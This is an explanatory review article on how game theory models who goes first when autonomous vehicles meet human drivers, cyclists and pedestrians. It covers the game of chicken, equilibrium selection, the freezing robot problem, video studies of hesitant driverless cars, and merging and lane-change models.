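# Game-theoretic models of social interaction between autonomous vehicles and human road users

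## Road encounters, driving software and basic game theory

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that software drives without a human at the controls. Sometimes an AV and a human driver, cyclist or pedestrian head for the same piece of road, and each one's best action depends on what the other does. The AV should go if the person will wait, and wait if the person will go, and the person faces the same problem with the AV. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such decisions, and researchers have used it to model how AVs and human road users settle who goes first.

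By September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 US cities (설, 2026, *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

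### What counts as an encounter

An encounter is a situation in which two road users are about to need the same space at the same time. A road user is anyone who controls their own movement on the road: a driver, a cyclist, a pedestrian or an AV. The idea comes from Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, who call it a "space-sharing conflict": an observer can reasonably infer that at least two road users are "intending to occupy the same region of space" at one moment in the near future. (Some older research on traffic safety used the word "encounter" more narrowly, for a meeting that is not immediately dangerous.)

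This term is broader than the "traffic conflict" of safety research, which exists only if the road users will collide unless somebody changes course or speed. Two drivers who both slow down well before a junction may never be on a collision course, yet each slowed because of the other. Markkula and colleagues wanted a term to cover such cases, because they make up much of ordinary driving.

Under their definition, whether a situation counts as a conflict also depends on the observer. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian walking towards the road while looking at a phone. The conflict is obvious to the driver, but there is none for the pedestrian, who has not seen the car. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian has probably noticed the car and means to stop would call it a potential conflict at most. Markkula and colleagues defend this looseness because road users have to act on what they can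 perceive and guess, as does an AV, which has no access to anybody's intentions.

Markkula and colleagues count an encounter as an interaction only if the conflict influences the behaviour of both sides. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a car passes at constant speed, and the driver pays the pedestrian no visible attention, there is no interaction because only the pedestrian has adapted. But if the driver glances over and then deliberately looks straight ahead to show that the car will not stop, there is an interaction. Recordings of positions and speeds could be identical in both cases, which makes it harder to learn about interaction from them.

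Three kinds of encounter come up often in this field. One is the merge, where a car on a slip road needs a place in a lane already full of traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, describe the cooperative form, in which a driver on the main road makes room and the merging driver understands the offer and takes it. They point out that the law forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers should open a gap in dense traffic.

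Another example is an intersection without traffic lights. Wang and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left while an oncoming car passes and a pedestrian crosses the road, so the turning driver has to handle two encounters at once. A traffic light removes most of this interaction. When one driver goes on green while another waits at red, neither would behave differently if the other were absent, so Wang and colleagues do not count them as interacting.

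The last is a pedestrian crossing the road in front of an approaching vehicle. The two differ greatly in speed and in what a collision would do to them, and the pedestrian has to judge the vehicle from the way it moves, which people do imperfectly. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, review evidence that pedestrians rely more on a car's distance than on how long it will take to arrive. If a fast car and a slow car are both four seconds away, the fast car is further off, so more people step out in front of it.

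### Perceive, predict, plan, control

Engineers usually build driving software as a chain of parts, each working on the output of the one before. Crosato and colleagues describe the standard arrangement. A perception module turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings and locates the vehicle. A prediction step estimates where the other road users will go. Planning then happens at two levels. Decision-making picks an action, such as "change lanes to the left", and path planning turns that action into a detailed trajectory the vehicle can physically follow. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

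Prediction finishes before planning starts, so the prediction cannot depend on the plan. For example, suppose an AV is on a slip road and a car is approaching on the main carriageway. By extending the car's current motion, the predictor predicts that it will hold its speed and reach the merge point at the same time as the AV. The planner then compares several possible AV trajectories with that one predicted path. Even if the other driver would slow down to let the AV in when it moved over early, the planner scores that trajectory as a near collision, because the predicted car never slows down. The planner therefore rejects the trajectory, and the AV brakes.

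Let *z* be everything the sensors have recorded so far, *a* the AV's plan and *h* the path the other person will take. The predictor supplies P(*h* | *z*), the probability of each path given the record. The planner picks the *a* with the lowest expected cost under those probabilities. To choose correctly, it would need P(*h* | *z*, *a*), the probability of each path given both the record and the AV carrying out *a*. The two probabilities are equal only if the other person ignores what the AV does.

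Such an AV does respond to other people's reactions, because its software runs through the chain many times a second. If the driver on the main road slows down, the next prediction will take account of it. But the AV cannot choose an action because of the reaction it will produce.

The difference matters in practice if people respond to vehicles strongly and quickly, and there is good reason to think they do. Crosato and colleagues cite findings that pedestrians felt comfortable and set off promptly when an approaching vehicle slowed early and braked lightly, but drew back when it braked harshly. Whether a pedestrian crosses therefore depends partly on the AV's plan. If an AV doesn't begin to slow until it can confidently predict that the pedestrian will cross, it withholds the cue the pedestrian is waiting for.

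Markkula and colleagues name two ways in which an AV can fail at this. It may be so cautious that it holds up traffic and frustrates the people around it, or it may cause a crash by doing something people do not expect. A fixed prediction can contribute to both. The slip-road case is an example of the first. For the second, suppose a driver has slowed because the AV was approaching briskly, and the AV predicts from the slowing alone that the car will stop. If the AV now slows down too, the driver no longer has that reason to slow and may well speed up again.

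*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) uses the term "single-agent" for methods that model one vehicle and treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, predefined or handled by a separate model. These methods need less computation and are simpler to train. They also match what an AV can know, since it can observe only the visible movements of other road users. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because not knowing what a driver intends is a reason to be uncertain about how the driver will respond to the AV, not to assume that the driver won't respond.

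Models built to describe interaction can have a related defect. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink argue in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* that most of them leave out communication between drivers and assume that the modelled driver responds to the other driver but does not actively influence them. AVs can also be built without the chain. 설 describes a system under development at Hyundai Motor Group and its software company 42dot, in which connected AI turns sensor data into an intended path without passing it through separately developed parts. Such a system has no separate forecast to hold fixed, but it may still not have learned how people respond to it.

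### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory starts from the dependence that the chain leaves out. A game has players, the actions each player can choose, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. The outcome depends on all the players' actions together, so a player can't evaluate an action without some view of what the others will do. Markkula and colleagues note that in work on road traffic, the payoffs very often reflect who gets through first, and a collision appears as a large negative payoff for both sides. Seconds gained or lost are a convenient unit. The AV's engineers decide its payoffs, while the human's have to be estimated.

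The usual illustration is the game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A tamer version happens on any street with cars parked along both sides. Two cars meet at a gap that is wide enough for one. Each driver can go or yield. Each would most like to go while the other yields. Yielding while the other goes costs a few seconds. If both yield, they sit facing each other and have to start again, which costs both of them rather more. If both go, they crash, and that is much the worst outcome for either. (In the original dare a double swerve is better than swerving alone, since neither driver is shamed. On the street it is worse, because nobody has got through. The analysis below comes out the same either way.)

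A best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. At the gap, a driver's best response is to yield if the other driver goes and to go if the other driver yields. The decision is hard because neither action is always best, so each driver has to consider what the other will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. (A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, such as "always yield".) If both drivers go at the gap, either would do better to yield, so that is not an equilibrium. If both yield, either would do better to go, so that is not one either. If one goes and the other yields, the outcome is an equilibrium, because the driver who goes already has the best outcome available and the driver who yields could change it only by causing a crash. With simple strategies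 like "always yield", there are therefore two equilibria, one in which the first car goes and one in which the second does, and each driver prefers the one in which they go.

In an equilibrium, each player does what is best given a belief about the other, and both beliefs are true. Driving software that predicts first and plans afterwards secures only the first of these conditions. Suppose two AVs with identical software meet at the gap, and each predicts that the other will keep going. Both planners respond correctly to that prediction by stopping, which makes both predictions false.

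Players may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among the actions with fixed probabilities, for example going three times in ten and yielding otherwise. The game of chicken has a third equilibrium of this type, in which each driver goes with exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent between going and yielding. If one driver went more often than this, the other would do better always to yield, and if less often, always to go. Oddly, each driver's probability of going therefore depends on the other's payoffs rather than their own. Both cars will also sometimes go at once, so an occasional crash is part of the equilibrium. Few drivers choose at random, but a modeller can instead read the probabilities as proportions of a population in which some drivers push through, others hang back, and nobody can tell from a distance which sort is coming.

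The theory narrows four outcomes down to two reasonable ones and a risky mixture, but something else has to determine which car goes first, such as a rule of the road, a gesture or one car's earlier arrival. The theory also rests on strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues build one of them into their definition of social interaction, in which road users consider each other's actions and reactions so as "to maximize benefits and minimize costs". This assumes that drivers do maximise something, and a model that uses the assumption still has to be compared with what they do. The same definition describes a sequence of acts with continuous feedback, whereas in the game at the gap each side makes a single choice.

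The simple game also requires both players to know they are in it. The pedestrian with the phone has not noticed the car, so they are not choosing a best response to it. An AV that relied on the equilibrium in which it goes and the pedestrian yields would be assuming a decision that the pedestrian is not making.

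## Whether interaction has been neglected beside perception and planning

In *Negotiating the traffic* (2019, first published in a journal in 2018), Chater, Misyak and colleagues argued that AV research was making impressive progress on sensing, but that the problem of how road users settle who goes first had "scarcely been addressed" in either transport research or the cognitive sciences. They wanted cognitive scientists to put as much effort into this problem as others had put into computer vision and machine learning.

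In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) similarly described localisation, mapping and planning as "well-understood" but interaction with other road users as "not yet developed". They applied "well-understood" only to surroundings that do not react to the vehicle, so planning among people who do react belongs with the undeveloped part.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had reached much the same view from watching the streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), he writes that people on quiet streets there step out into a gap and check that the next car is slowing before they go further. In a busier square nearby, pedestrians sometimes wave through a driver who has waited patiently. In parts of New York, pedestrians and drivers avoid eye contact to force the other side to yield.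 Brooks concluded that an AV able to drive in one district might be poorly prepared for the next, and that AVs without these skills would be "very wimpy drivers" and slow everybody down. His evidence is personal observation rather than a study, but it gives specific examples of what the software would have to know.

### One signal, two meanings

An AV that predicts first and plans afterwards treats other drivers as moving objects. Chater and colleagues object that such prediction becomes circular when both drivers rely on it. What driver A should expect of driver C depends on what C expects of A, which depends on what C thinks A expects, and so on. A Nash equilibrium resolves this circularity, but the game of chicken has more than one, so each driver still has to work out which one the other has in mind. Chater and colleagues propose that drivers do what they would have agreed on if they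 had been able to talk, a theory known as virtual bargaining.

A programmer could try to handle interaction with rules, for example that a car may enter the oncoming lane only if nobody will collide as long as everyone else keeps the same speed and path. Chater and colleagues question this approach using four versions of one situation, in which car A must enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction while car C approaches from the other direction.

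In the simplest version, C is in its own lane and so seems to have priority, but it is moving slowly enough for A to get past first unless C is speeding up. In the next version, C signals left and there is a side road opposite the obstruction. C seems to be heading for the space A needs, so A should wait. The third version adds a small driveway. The same signal may now mean that C will turn off there and leave the way clear, in which case A should go. The driver of A can't tell from the signal alone which turning C intends to take. In the last version, C flashes its headlights, which could mean "after you" or "I'm coming", depending on how C's speed changes and on local habit.

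A rule that depends on the signal alone will therefore fail. A longer list of rules might still work, since the programmer could add one for driveways. Chater and colleagues say only that a closed set of rules is "difficult and perhaps impossible" to write, and they worry that there will always be another exception. They say that such situations arise routinely in towns, which is plausible, but they constructed these cases rather than recording them, so the figure doesn't show how often such situations occur.

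### Four ways to deploy AVs

Chater and colleagues also describe four ways to put AVs on the road, only one of which requires software that negotiates as well as a person does.

| Deployment | Negotiating skill the software needs | Challenge for cognitive science | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked AVs mixed with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Human-level | Hard | Passing a motoring version of the Turing test |
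| Vehicles that show publicly whether software or a human is driving | Below human-level, because a human takes over in difficult encounters | Medium | Autopilot in aircraft |
| Distinctive "pods" with simple, predictable behaviour and no manual control | Simple reactions, to which people adjust | Routine | Ordinary use of a machine |
| AVs on roads of their own | None | Minimal | Driverless underground trains |

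They acknowledge two problems with handing difficult encounters to a human. Someone who has been busy with something else can't take in a half-finished encounter quickly enough to resolve it. The software also has to recognise that an encounter is difficult before it can hand over, which may take the same skill as dealing with it. They compare this to chess, where it is hard to tell whether a position is difficult without struggling to solve it.

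Chater later leaned towards separate roads. In an article for Warwick Business School, he called these problems too hard for current algorithms and doubted that machine learning would solve them, because it would need data on a vast range of situations. This was too pessimistic, given the scale of Waymo's driverless service in ordinary traffic. Waymo's taxis don't fit the table well. They are a little like the pods, because they are easy to recognise and no passenger can take over the driving, but they mix with other road users and their behaviour is far from simple. The table leaves out the possibility that a company could run a useful service with software that negotiates worse than a human driver.

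### The freezing robot

Roboticists had already found a reason why better forecasts would not be enough. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, examined the freezing robot problem, which arises when a mobile robot has to cross a crowd. If the crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a workable path usually exists.

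Trautman and Krause showed that even a perfect forecast of people's movements may not help a robot navigate a crowd, and Trautman and Patel reproduce the argument in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. Other researchers had blamed the difficulty on uncertainty, so the remedy seemed to be sharper forecasts. The further ahead a robot forecasts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until those areas cover the whole floor.

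In simplified form, let J(*r*, *h*) be the cost of robot path *r* when the people take paths *h*. A planner that has only a probability distribution over *h* picks the single *r* with the lowest expected cost. A planner given *h* in advance could pick the best *r* for each *h*, so its average cost would be E[min J(*r*, *h*)], where the minimum is over *r*. Better forecasting cannot reduce the average cost below this value. In a dense crowd, this value is so high that the planner freezes even with perfect forecasts.

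Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes people walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder. A perfect forecast of their paths contains no gap, so the robot has to go round them, even when they would have let it through. In one of his trials, a robot collided with a wall while trying to make way for people. The error lies in treating the forecast as fixed, as the usual chain of driving software also does, when people make room for one another.

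Assuming that everybody will give way is no better. Trautman and Krause warned that a planner with that assumption in effect treats the crowd as under its control, which makes the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. A planner can still make its forecast depend on its own plan, provided that it has a realistic model of how people respond. Trautman and Krause instead treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and estimated the probability of everybody's paths together. Their model multiplies the separate forecasts for each person and the robot by a term that shrinks whenever two paths come too close at the same moment. A combination of paths in which several people each shift a little can therefore be more probable than one in which a single person does all the avoiding. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the most probable combination, then observes the crowd again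 and recalculates.

The 2010 paper tested this on recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues then completed 488 runs over about three months in which a robot had to travel six metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner with no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for a cooperative planner that also allowed for uncertainty about where people were going. Above 0.8 people per square metre, which is nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed.

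An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in case of emergency, and probably affected how the crowd behaved. People may also make room less readily for a car than for a small robot. The result still applies to the AV on the slip road. If its planner assumes that no driver will open a gap, better forecasts will not help it merge into dense traffic.

### AVs on video

Outsiders can't easily find out how often AVs freeze in traffic, because companies keep their test data private. Barry Brown, who studies human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, turned to YouTube videos. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes an early collection of 93 videos, most of them of Tesla's Autopilot and nine of Google's self-driving cars. In one, a Google car creeps forward at a four-way stop, as drivers do to show that they mean to go next, but moves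 so little that the other driver doesn't notice.

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen later analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their most striking case. A family of four is waiting at the kerb to cross a residential street. A driverless car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off again, so the game goes from both sides yielding to both sides going, and the family jumps back onto the pavement.

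In *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, Choi reports another case from the same study, in which a car with the right of way at an intersection let five others go first. The other drivers had slowed down to show that they would yield, but according to Brown, the software did not recognize the signal.

Brown has since filmed AVs in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (last updated March 2026), he says that they take a very long time to decide at four-way stops, and sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, then stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University spent long periods riding on self-driving shuttle buses and filming them. She argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode", because a vehicle that stops when its software is uncertain is still doing something that other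 people have to interpret. She says that if they are making room for the vehicle, it should promptly take the opportunity.

These studies establish that the failures happen and show in detail how they unfold. They can't show how common the failures are, because enthusiasts chose what to film and post, and nobody counted the encounters that went smoothly. The 2023 footage also mixes Waymo's cars with Teslas, which have a human at the controls and so are not AVs in the sense used here. The Stockholm account doesn't report how much footage it used.

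Some of the halts may have little to do with interaction. Brown told the University of Copenhagen that AVs in San Francisco had stopped and blocked traffic because of fog, which could just as well be a failure of sensing. In his article for The Conversation, *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, he writes that halting was the most common response to anything unusual in his recordings. His examples include a slightly misplaced traffic cone and a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. Perception was perhaps less settled than the claim of neglect implied.

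### Publications, industry and tests with people

The claim that interaction had "scarcely been addressed" was wrong about the research published by 2018. Bjørnskau wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo on game theory and road-user interaction in 1994. In 1999, Kita modelled merging as a game between the merging driver and a driver on the main road, and fitted the model to observations of real traffic. Elvik published a review of such work in 2014.

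Chater and colleagues cite none of the three. Their only reference for the claim of neglect is a 2016 slide presentation by Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They do cite Brown and Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), which itself cites several counterexamples. Juhlin wrote in 2001 about what the social side of traffic meant for the design of "artificial drivers". Wei, Dolan and Litkouhi published work on the social behaviour of AVs at motorway entrances in 2013, and Sadigh and colleagues published a planner in 2016 that took account of its effects on human drivers.

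The claim that interaction has received less work than perception and planning is easier to defend, since there are only a few dozen papers on interaction, far fewer than on computer vision. But none of these authors counted papers, researchers or money, so the comparison is an impression. That impression persists in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, where Lin and Tian (2025) write that the great progress in path planning has been in driving without interaction.

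There is now clearly a large literature on interaction. The review by Wang and colleagues is 180 pages long, and *A Review of Game Theory Models of Lane Changing* is devoted to a single manoeuvre. Crosato and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, as did Rahmani and colleagues in 2026. But the coverage is uneven. Wang and colleagues leave out pedestrians and cyclists and give only about nine pages to computational models of human cognition, which lends some support to Chater's complaint about his own discipline. Lin and Tian organise their survey around highways, merging, roundabouts, intersections without signals and racing, with no separate section on crossing pedestrians.

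Neglect in industry is harder to judge. Jaguar Land Rover helped pay for the paper by Chater and colleagues and employed one of its authors, so at least one carmaker took the problem seriously. The videos show what AVs did but not how much work went into the software. Waymo's ride numbers do not prove that its software negotiates well, because other road users may be accommodating its cars. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) found that delivery robots got through busy streets because the people there accommodated them. As of 2026, the double starts continue and the companies' own evidence remains mostly private.

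The claim of neglect is strongest for tests with real people. When Trautman reviewed earlier work on robots in crowds, he found that researchers had tested most models of interaction in simulation, and one of the most promising with a single scripted person in a laboratory. Research on AVs has moved beyond that. Kalantari (2023) used a distributed simulator to study who goes first when a vehicle meets a pedestrian, and tested models of the encounter on data from real traffic. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025) reports how pedestrians' trust and behaviour changed as they met driverless taxis at city intersections without signals. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes a framework for judging these controllers by their effects on people. But people in a simulator face no risk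 of injury from the vehicle, and a study of commercial taxis can't compare models of interaction unless the company reveals which one its cars use. Trautman's cafeteria trial compared models using the same robot and the same kind of crowd, a design that is still unusual.

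## Writing an encounter down as a game

Anyone who models an encounter as a game has to decide who the players are, what actions and information each one has, and how each one ranks the possible outcomes. These modelling decisions come before any calculation and can change its result.

### Players, actions and knowledge

A road user is a player in the game if they have a choice to make and the others' behaviour affects it. Ji and Levinson report in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing* that most models of lane changing have two players with two actions each. In a merge, the players are usually the driver on the slip road and the driver who would end up just behind them. In *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, Arbis and Dixit (2019) leave everyone else out because they consider the interaction between those two dominant.

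A vehicle can also affect the game without being a player. Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, include the car ahead in the lane the merging driver wants to enter. It makes no choices, but its position and speed affect how much the two players can gain and how much they risk.

The simplest actions are go and yield. The modeller needs a rule for inferring a driver's choice from recorded movements. Arbis and Dixit counted drivers on the main road as yielding if their car was slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared when the back of the merging car passed the front of theirs. They set the threshold above zero because the recorded accelerations contained small errors.

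*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) lets the players choose whole trajectories instead. Each player picks a new trajectory every 1.3 seconds for four seconds, and each trajectory counts as either waiting or proceeding. A driver can therefore start to go and then decide to wait. The game also becomes much larger. If two players each had five trajectories to choose from in every round, three rounds could play out in 25 × 25 × 25, or 15,625, ways.

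The modeller also has to decide the order of moves. Arbis and Dixit have both drivers choose at the same time, because neither has long to decide. If one driver commits to a move first and the other sees it before responding, the game is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game.

Ji and colleagues make the usual assumptions that each driver knows the other's payoffs (complete information) and everything that has happened so far (perfect information). Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, consider perfect information unrealistic for drivers who rely on sight alone.

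A game can represent players who lack information about each other. *ドライバーの交通ルール認識と危険回避行動の推移に関するモデル分析* (Kita and Tanimoto, 2000) models an encounter between a driver entering a roundabout and one already on it. It assumes that there are two types of driver, who understand the priority rule differently. Neither driver knows the other's type, so each relies on an estimate of how common the two types are and revises it with experience.

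### What the payoffs count

Most payoffs combine time with the risk of a collision, so the modeller needs a common unit for both. Ji and colleagues use money. They convert gains in speed using the value people put on their time. They convert risk by multiplying a measure of how close the cars are to colliding by the chance of severe injury and the cost of that injury. The cost is a fraction of the value of a statistical life, the sum economists assign to preventing one death: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 1 for a death.

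In Sarkar and colleagues' model, each player considers only safety when the safety score is at or below a personal threshold, and only progress when it is above, which avoids an exchange rate between the two. To represent the law, the model subtracts 0.25 from the safety score of anyone who ignores the right of way, on a scale from −1 to 1. A modeller could treat discomfort similarly, for example with a penalty for hard braking.

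*Players' Payoff Estimation Model in Game Situation* (Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama, 2003) presents a way to infer human drivers' payoffs from their observed choices.

### Solving the narrow-gap example

The two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and their payoffs are in seconds. If one goes and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second loses 4. If both yield, each loses 6. If both go, they crash, and each loses the equivalent of 200. In each cell below, car A's payoff comes first.

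| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −200, −200 | 0, −4 |
| **Car A yields** | −4, 0 | −6, −6 |

Yielding is the best response to a car that goes, because −4 is better than −200, and going is the best response to a car that yields, because 0 is better than −6. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomness), and in each of them one car goes and the other yields.

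To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose that B goes with probability *p*. A's expected payoff from going is −200*p*. A's expected payoff from yielding is −4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2*p* − 6. A's driver is indifferent when the two are equal:

−200*p* = 2*p* − 6, so *p* = 6/202, or about 3%.

The game is symmetric, so A also goes about 3% of the time. Both cars yield in 94% of encounters, exactly one goes in just under 6%, and both go in about 0.09%. Each driver's expected payoff is −5.9, which is worse than the −4 for yielding while the other goes, because nearly all encounters are standoffs.

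The 3% is also the break-even point for A's driver, who should go only if the chance that B will go is below 3%. An AV in A's place would therefore have to predict with more than 97% confidence that B will yield. With less confidence, it will stop, like the robot that froze in the crowd.

Two hundred seconds is little more than three minutes, which is very cheap for a crash. If a crash costs 2,000 instead, the two pure equilibria stay exactly as they were, but the mixed one changes:

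| In the mixed equilibrium | Crash costs 200 | Crash costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car goes | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Both yield | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Exactly one goes | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Both go | 1 encounter in about 1,100 | 1 encounter in about 111,000 |
| Expected payoff for each driver | −5.94 | −5.99 |

Crashes become about a hundred times rarer, but almost nobody gets through on the first attempt. The break-even point also changes, so an AV would now go only if it were at least 99.7% sure that the other driver would yield.

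The mixed equilibrium may not predict well what people do. Suppose that A's crash cost rises to 2,000, perhaps because A is an AV whose maker fears bad publicity, while B's payoffs stay the same. A still goes 3% of the time, since that keeps B's driver indifferent, but B's driver now goes only 0.3% of the time. One would expect B's driver to go more often when A has more to lose from a crash.

### Choosing between equilibria

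Solving this game doesn't settle who goes first. Two planners could each solve it correctly and still crash if A acts on the equilibrium in which A goes and B acts on the one in which B goes. They need a way to arrive at the same equilibrium. If both obeyed a signal that gave each of them priority half the time, each would lose two seconds on average instead of nearly six.

One approach is to build a selection rule into the planner. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) selects the equilibrium with the lowest total cost to everyone involved. This works when one side has more to lose by waiting. At the narrow gap it leaves a tie, because the total is −4 whichever car goes first. Even when the rule selects one equilibrium, it helps only if the human driver selects the same one.

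### Kita's merging model

*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) was the first well-known application of game theory to traffic. Earlier research had considered how main-road traffic affects a merging car, but not how the merging car affects main-road traffic, even though drivers on the main road often move to the next lane to make room. Kita therefore modelled the two drivers together, each choosing the best action while forecasting the other's.

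Game theory had been applied to traffic before Kita's model. Arbis and Dixit list a 1974 paper by Prentice, and Kita had published an earlier version of the model with Kubozono in 1994. But Ji and Levinson credit Kita with bringing game theory to lane changing and inspiring the models that followed.

The merging driver can merge or hold back, and the main-road driver can change lanes or stay. The payoffs depend on time to collision, which is the distance between two cars divided by their closing speed. If the car behind is 30 metres away and 5 metres per second faster, the time to collision is six seconds. Merging exposes the driver to the car coming up behind, while changing lanes to make room exposes the main-road driver to faster traffic in the next lane.

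Kita compared the model with video recordings of an on-ramp and concluded that it helped to explain how cars behave there, though this does not establish that drivers reason as the model assumes. In *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita describes the players as using mixed strategies, but the game has several equilibria. *In-Advance Lane Changing and Traffic Volume Distribution over Lanes*, by Kita, Maeda and Haraguchi, describes two later attempts to determine which equilibrium occurs. The first derived the answer and checked it against observations, and the second estimated the selection from data.

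Kang and Rakha criticise Kita's model for holding both cars' speeds constant during the merge, even though drivers on a slip road are usually accelerating. In their model, the merging driver can change lanes, wait for the other car to pass or move up to a gap further forward. The two drivers play the game repeatedly as they approach. The model correctly predicted about 86% of the drivers' decisions in recorded American merges. They note that drivers seldom compete outright for a gap, so many of those decisions may have been easy to predict.

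### A taxonomy of traffic conflicts

Besides merging, road users also interact at fixed conflict points, such as intersections and roundabouts. Sarkar and colleagues sorted behaviour at these points by how each road user first responds to the right of way and whether they later change what they do because of the other road user. Clips filmed in New York illustrate the categories.

| First move | No later change | Later change |
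|---|---|---|
| Has the right of way and goes (adherence) | A pedestrian keeps walking steadily while a car turns towards the crossing | The pedestrian slows, hurries or stops for the car |
| Has the right of way and waits (relinquishment) | The pedestrian goes on waiting even though the car waits too | The pedestrian sees the car waiting and crosses after all |
| Lacks the right of way and goes (violation) | A driver keeps turning while the other side tries to reclaim priority | The driver gives up the turn, or speeds up to clear the way |

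A road user who lacks the right of way and waits is also following the rule. A road user can go assertively, as when a driver accelerates hard to discourage someone from cutting in. Either side may also take another path. In one example, a pedestrian and a turning car stop for each other, and the pedestrian ends the deadlock by walking around behind the car.

These categories show how much a two-by-two matrix compresses an encounter. At the narrow gap, a payoff of −6 stands for the whole standoff, however it ends, and no cell represents a driver who goes and then backs off.

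Sarkar and colleagues then simulated 3,750 games at a New York intersection to compare two ways of solving the same game. In one scenario, a pedestrian with the right of way has started to cross in front of a turning car. Ideally, the pedestrian keeps walking and the car waits. A model in which people reason only one step ahead produced this outcome in about 30% of games, compared with under 10% for a near-equilibrium model. In both models, the pedestrian and the car often waited for each other. The simulation ran through every combination of risk tolerance instead of using the mix found on the street, so these percentages don't estimate how often New Yorkers behave this way.

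In both models, the side with the right of way stuck to its first move more often than not, even though no simulated player was distracted. A pedestrian who keeps walking without slowing may therefore have seen the car and expect it to stop, so an AV can't conclude from the steady pace alone that the pedestrian hasn't noticed it.

### Common errors

Modellers sometimes choose payoffs for convenience. Arbis and Dixit distinguish models fitted to observed traffic from those with "arbitrarily specified incentives", and they fitted their own to 397 recorded merges. Their matrix still makes a convenient assumption, that giving way is worth the same to the main-road driver whether or not the other car merges. A standoff is therefore no worse for that driver than letting the other car in. At the narrow gap, the same simplification would change the −6 to −4. Each car would then go 2% of the time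 in the mixed equilibrium, and each driver's expected payoff would be −4, no worse than yielding to the other car.

Another error is to leave out an action that people use. Drivers at a narrow gap often creep forward to see how the other driver reacts, which carries little risk and can end the standoff. If a model's only actions are go and yield, creeping has to be counted as one or the other. Filtering the data can also remove this behaviour. Arbis and Dixit began with 735 interactions and dropped every one in which either vehicle was moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour, which removed almost half of them and probably most of the creeping.

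Some drivers act before the modelled game begins. Kita and colleagues filmed merging sections of a Japanese expressway from a radio-controlled helicopter and found that 18 to 27% of main-road vehicles left the lane next to the slip road in the last 200 metres before it. More did so where more traffic was merging. Kang and Rakha leave this lane change out because, they argue, it involves no interaction with the merging car. That is reasonable for a model of the merge itself, but the drivers who stay in the lane may be less accommodating than average, or may have had no room to move.

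Leaving out a third road user can make the solution unsafe. Suppose B yields at the gap, A goes through, and B then sets off and meets a cyclist who was following A. Both drivers played an equilibrium of the two-car game, but that game did not include the cyclist. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that a single optional lane change delays four or five surrounding vehicles, so two-player models also tend to understate the delay caused by pushing in.

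A third road user can help settle who goes first. Suppose that a van behind B wants to turn into a driveway that B would block while waiting. If B yields, B and the van each lose four seconds, eight in total, whereas if A yields, the total is still four. Under the rule used by Zhang and colleagues, B should now go first, but only if the modeller has counted the van.

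## Deciding who moves first

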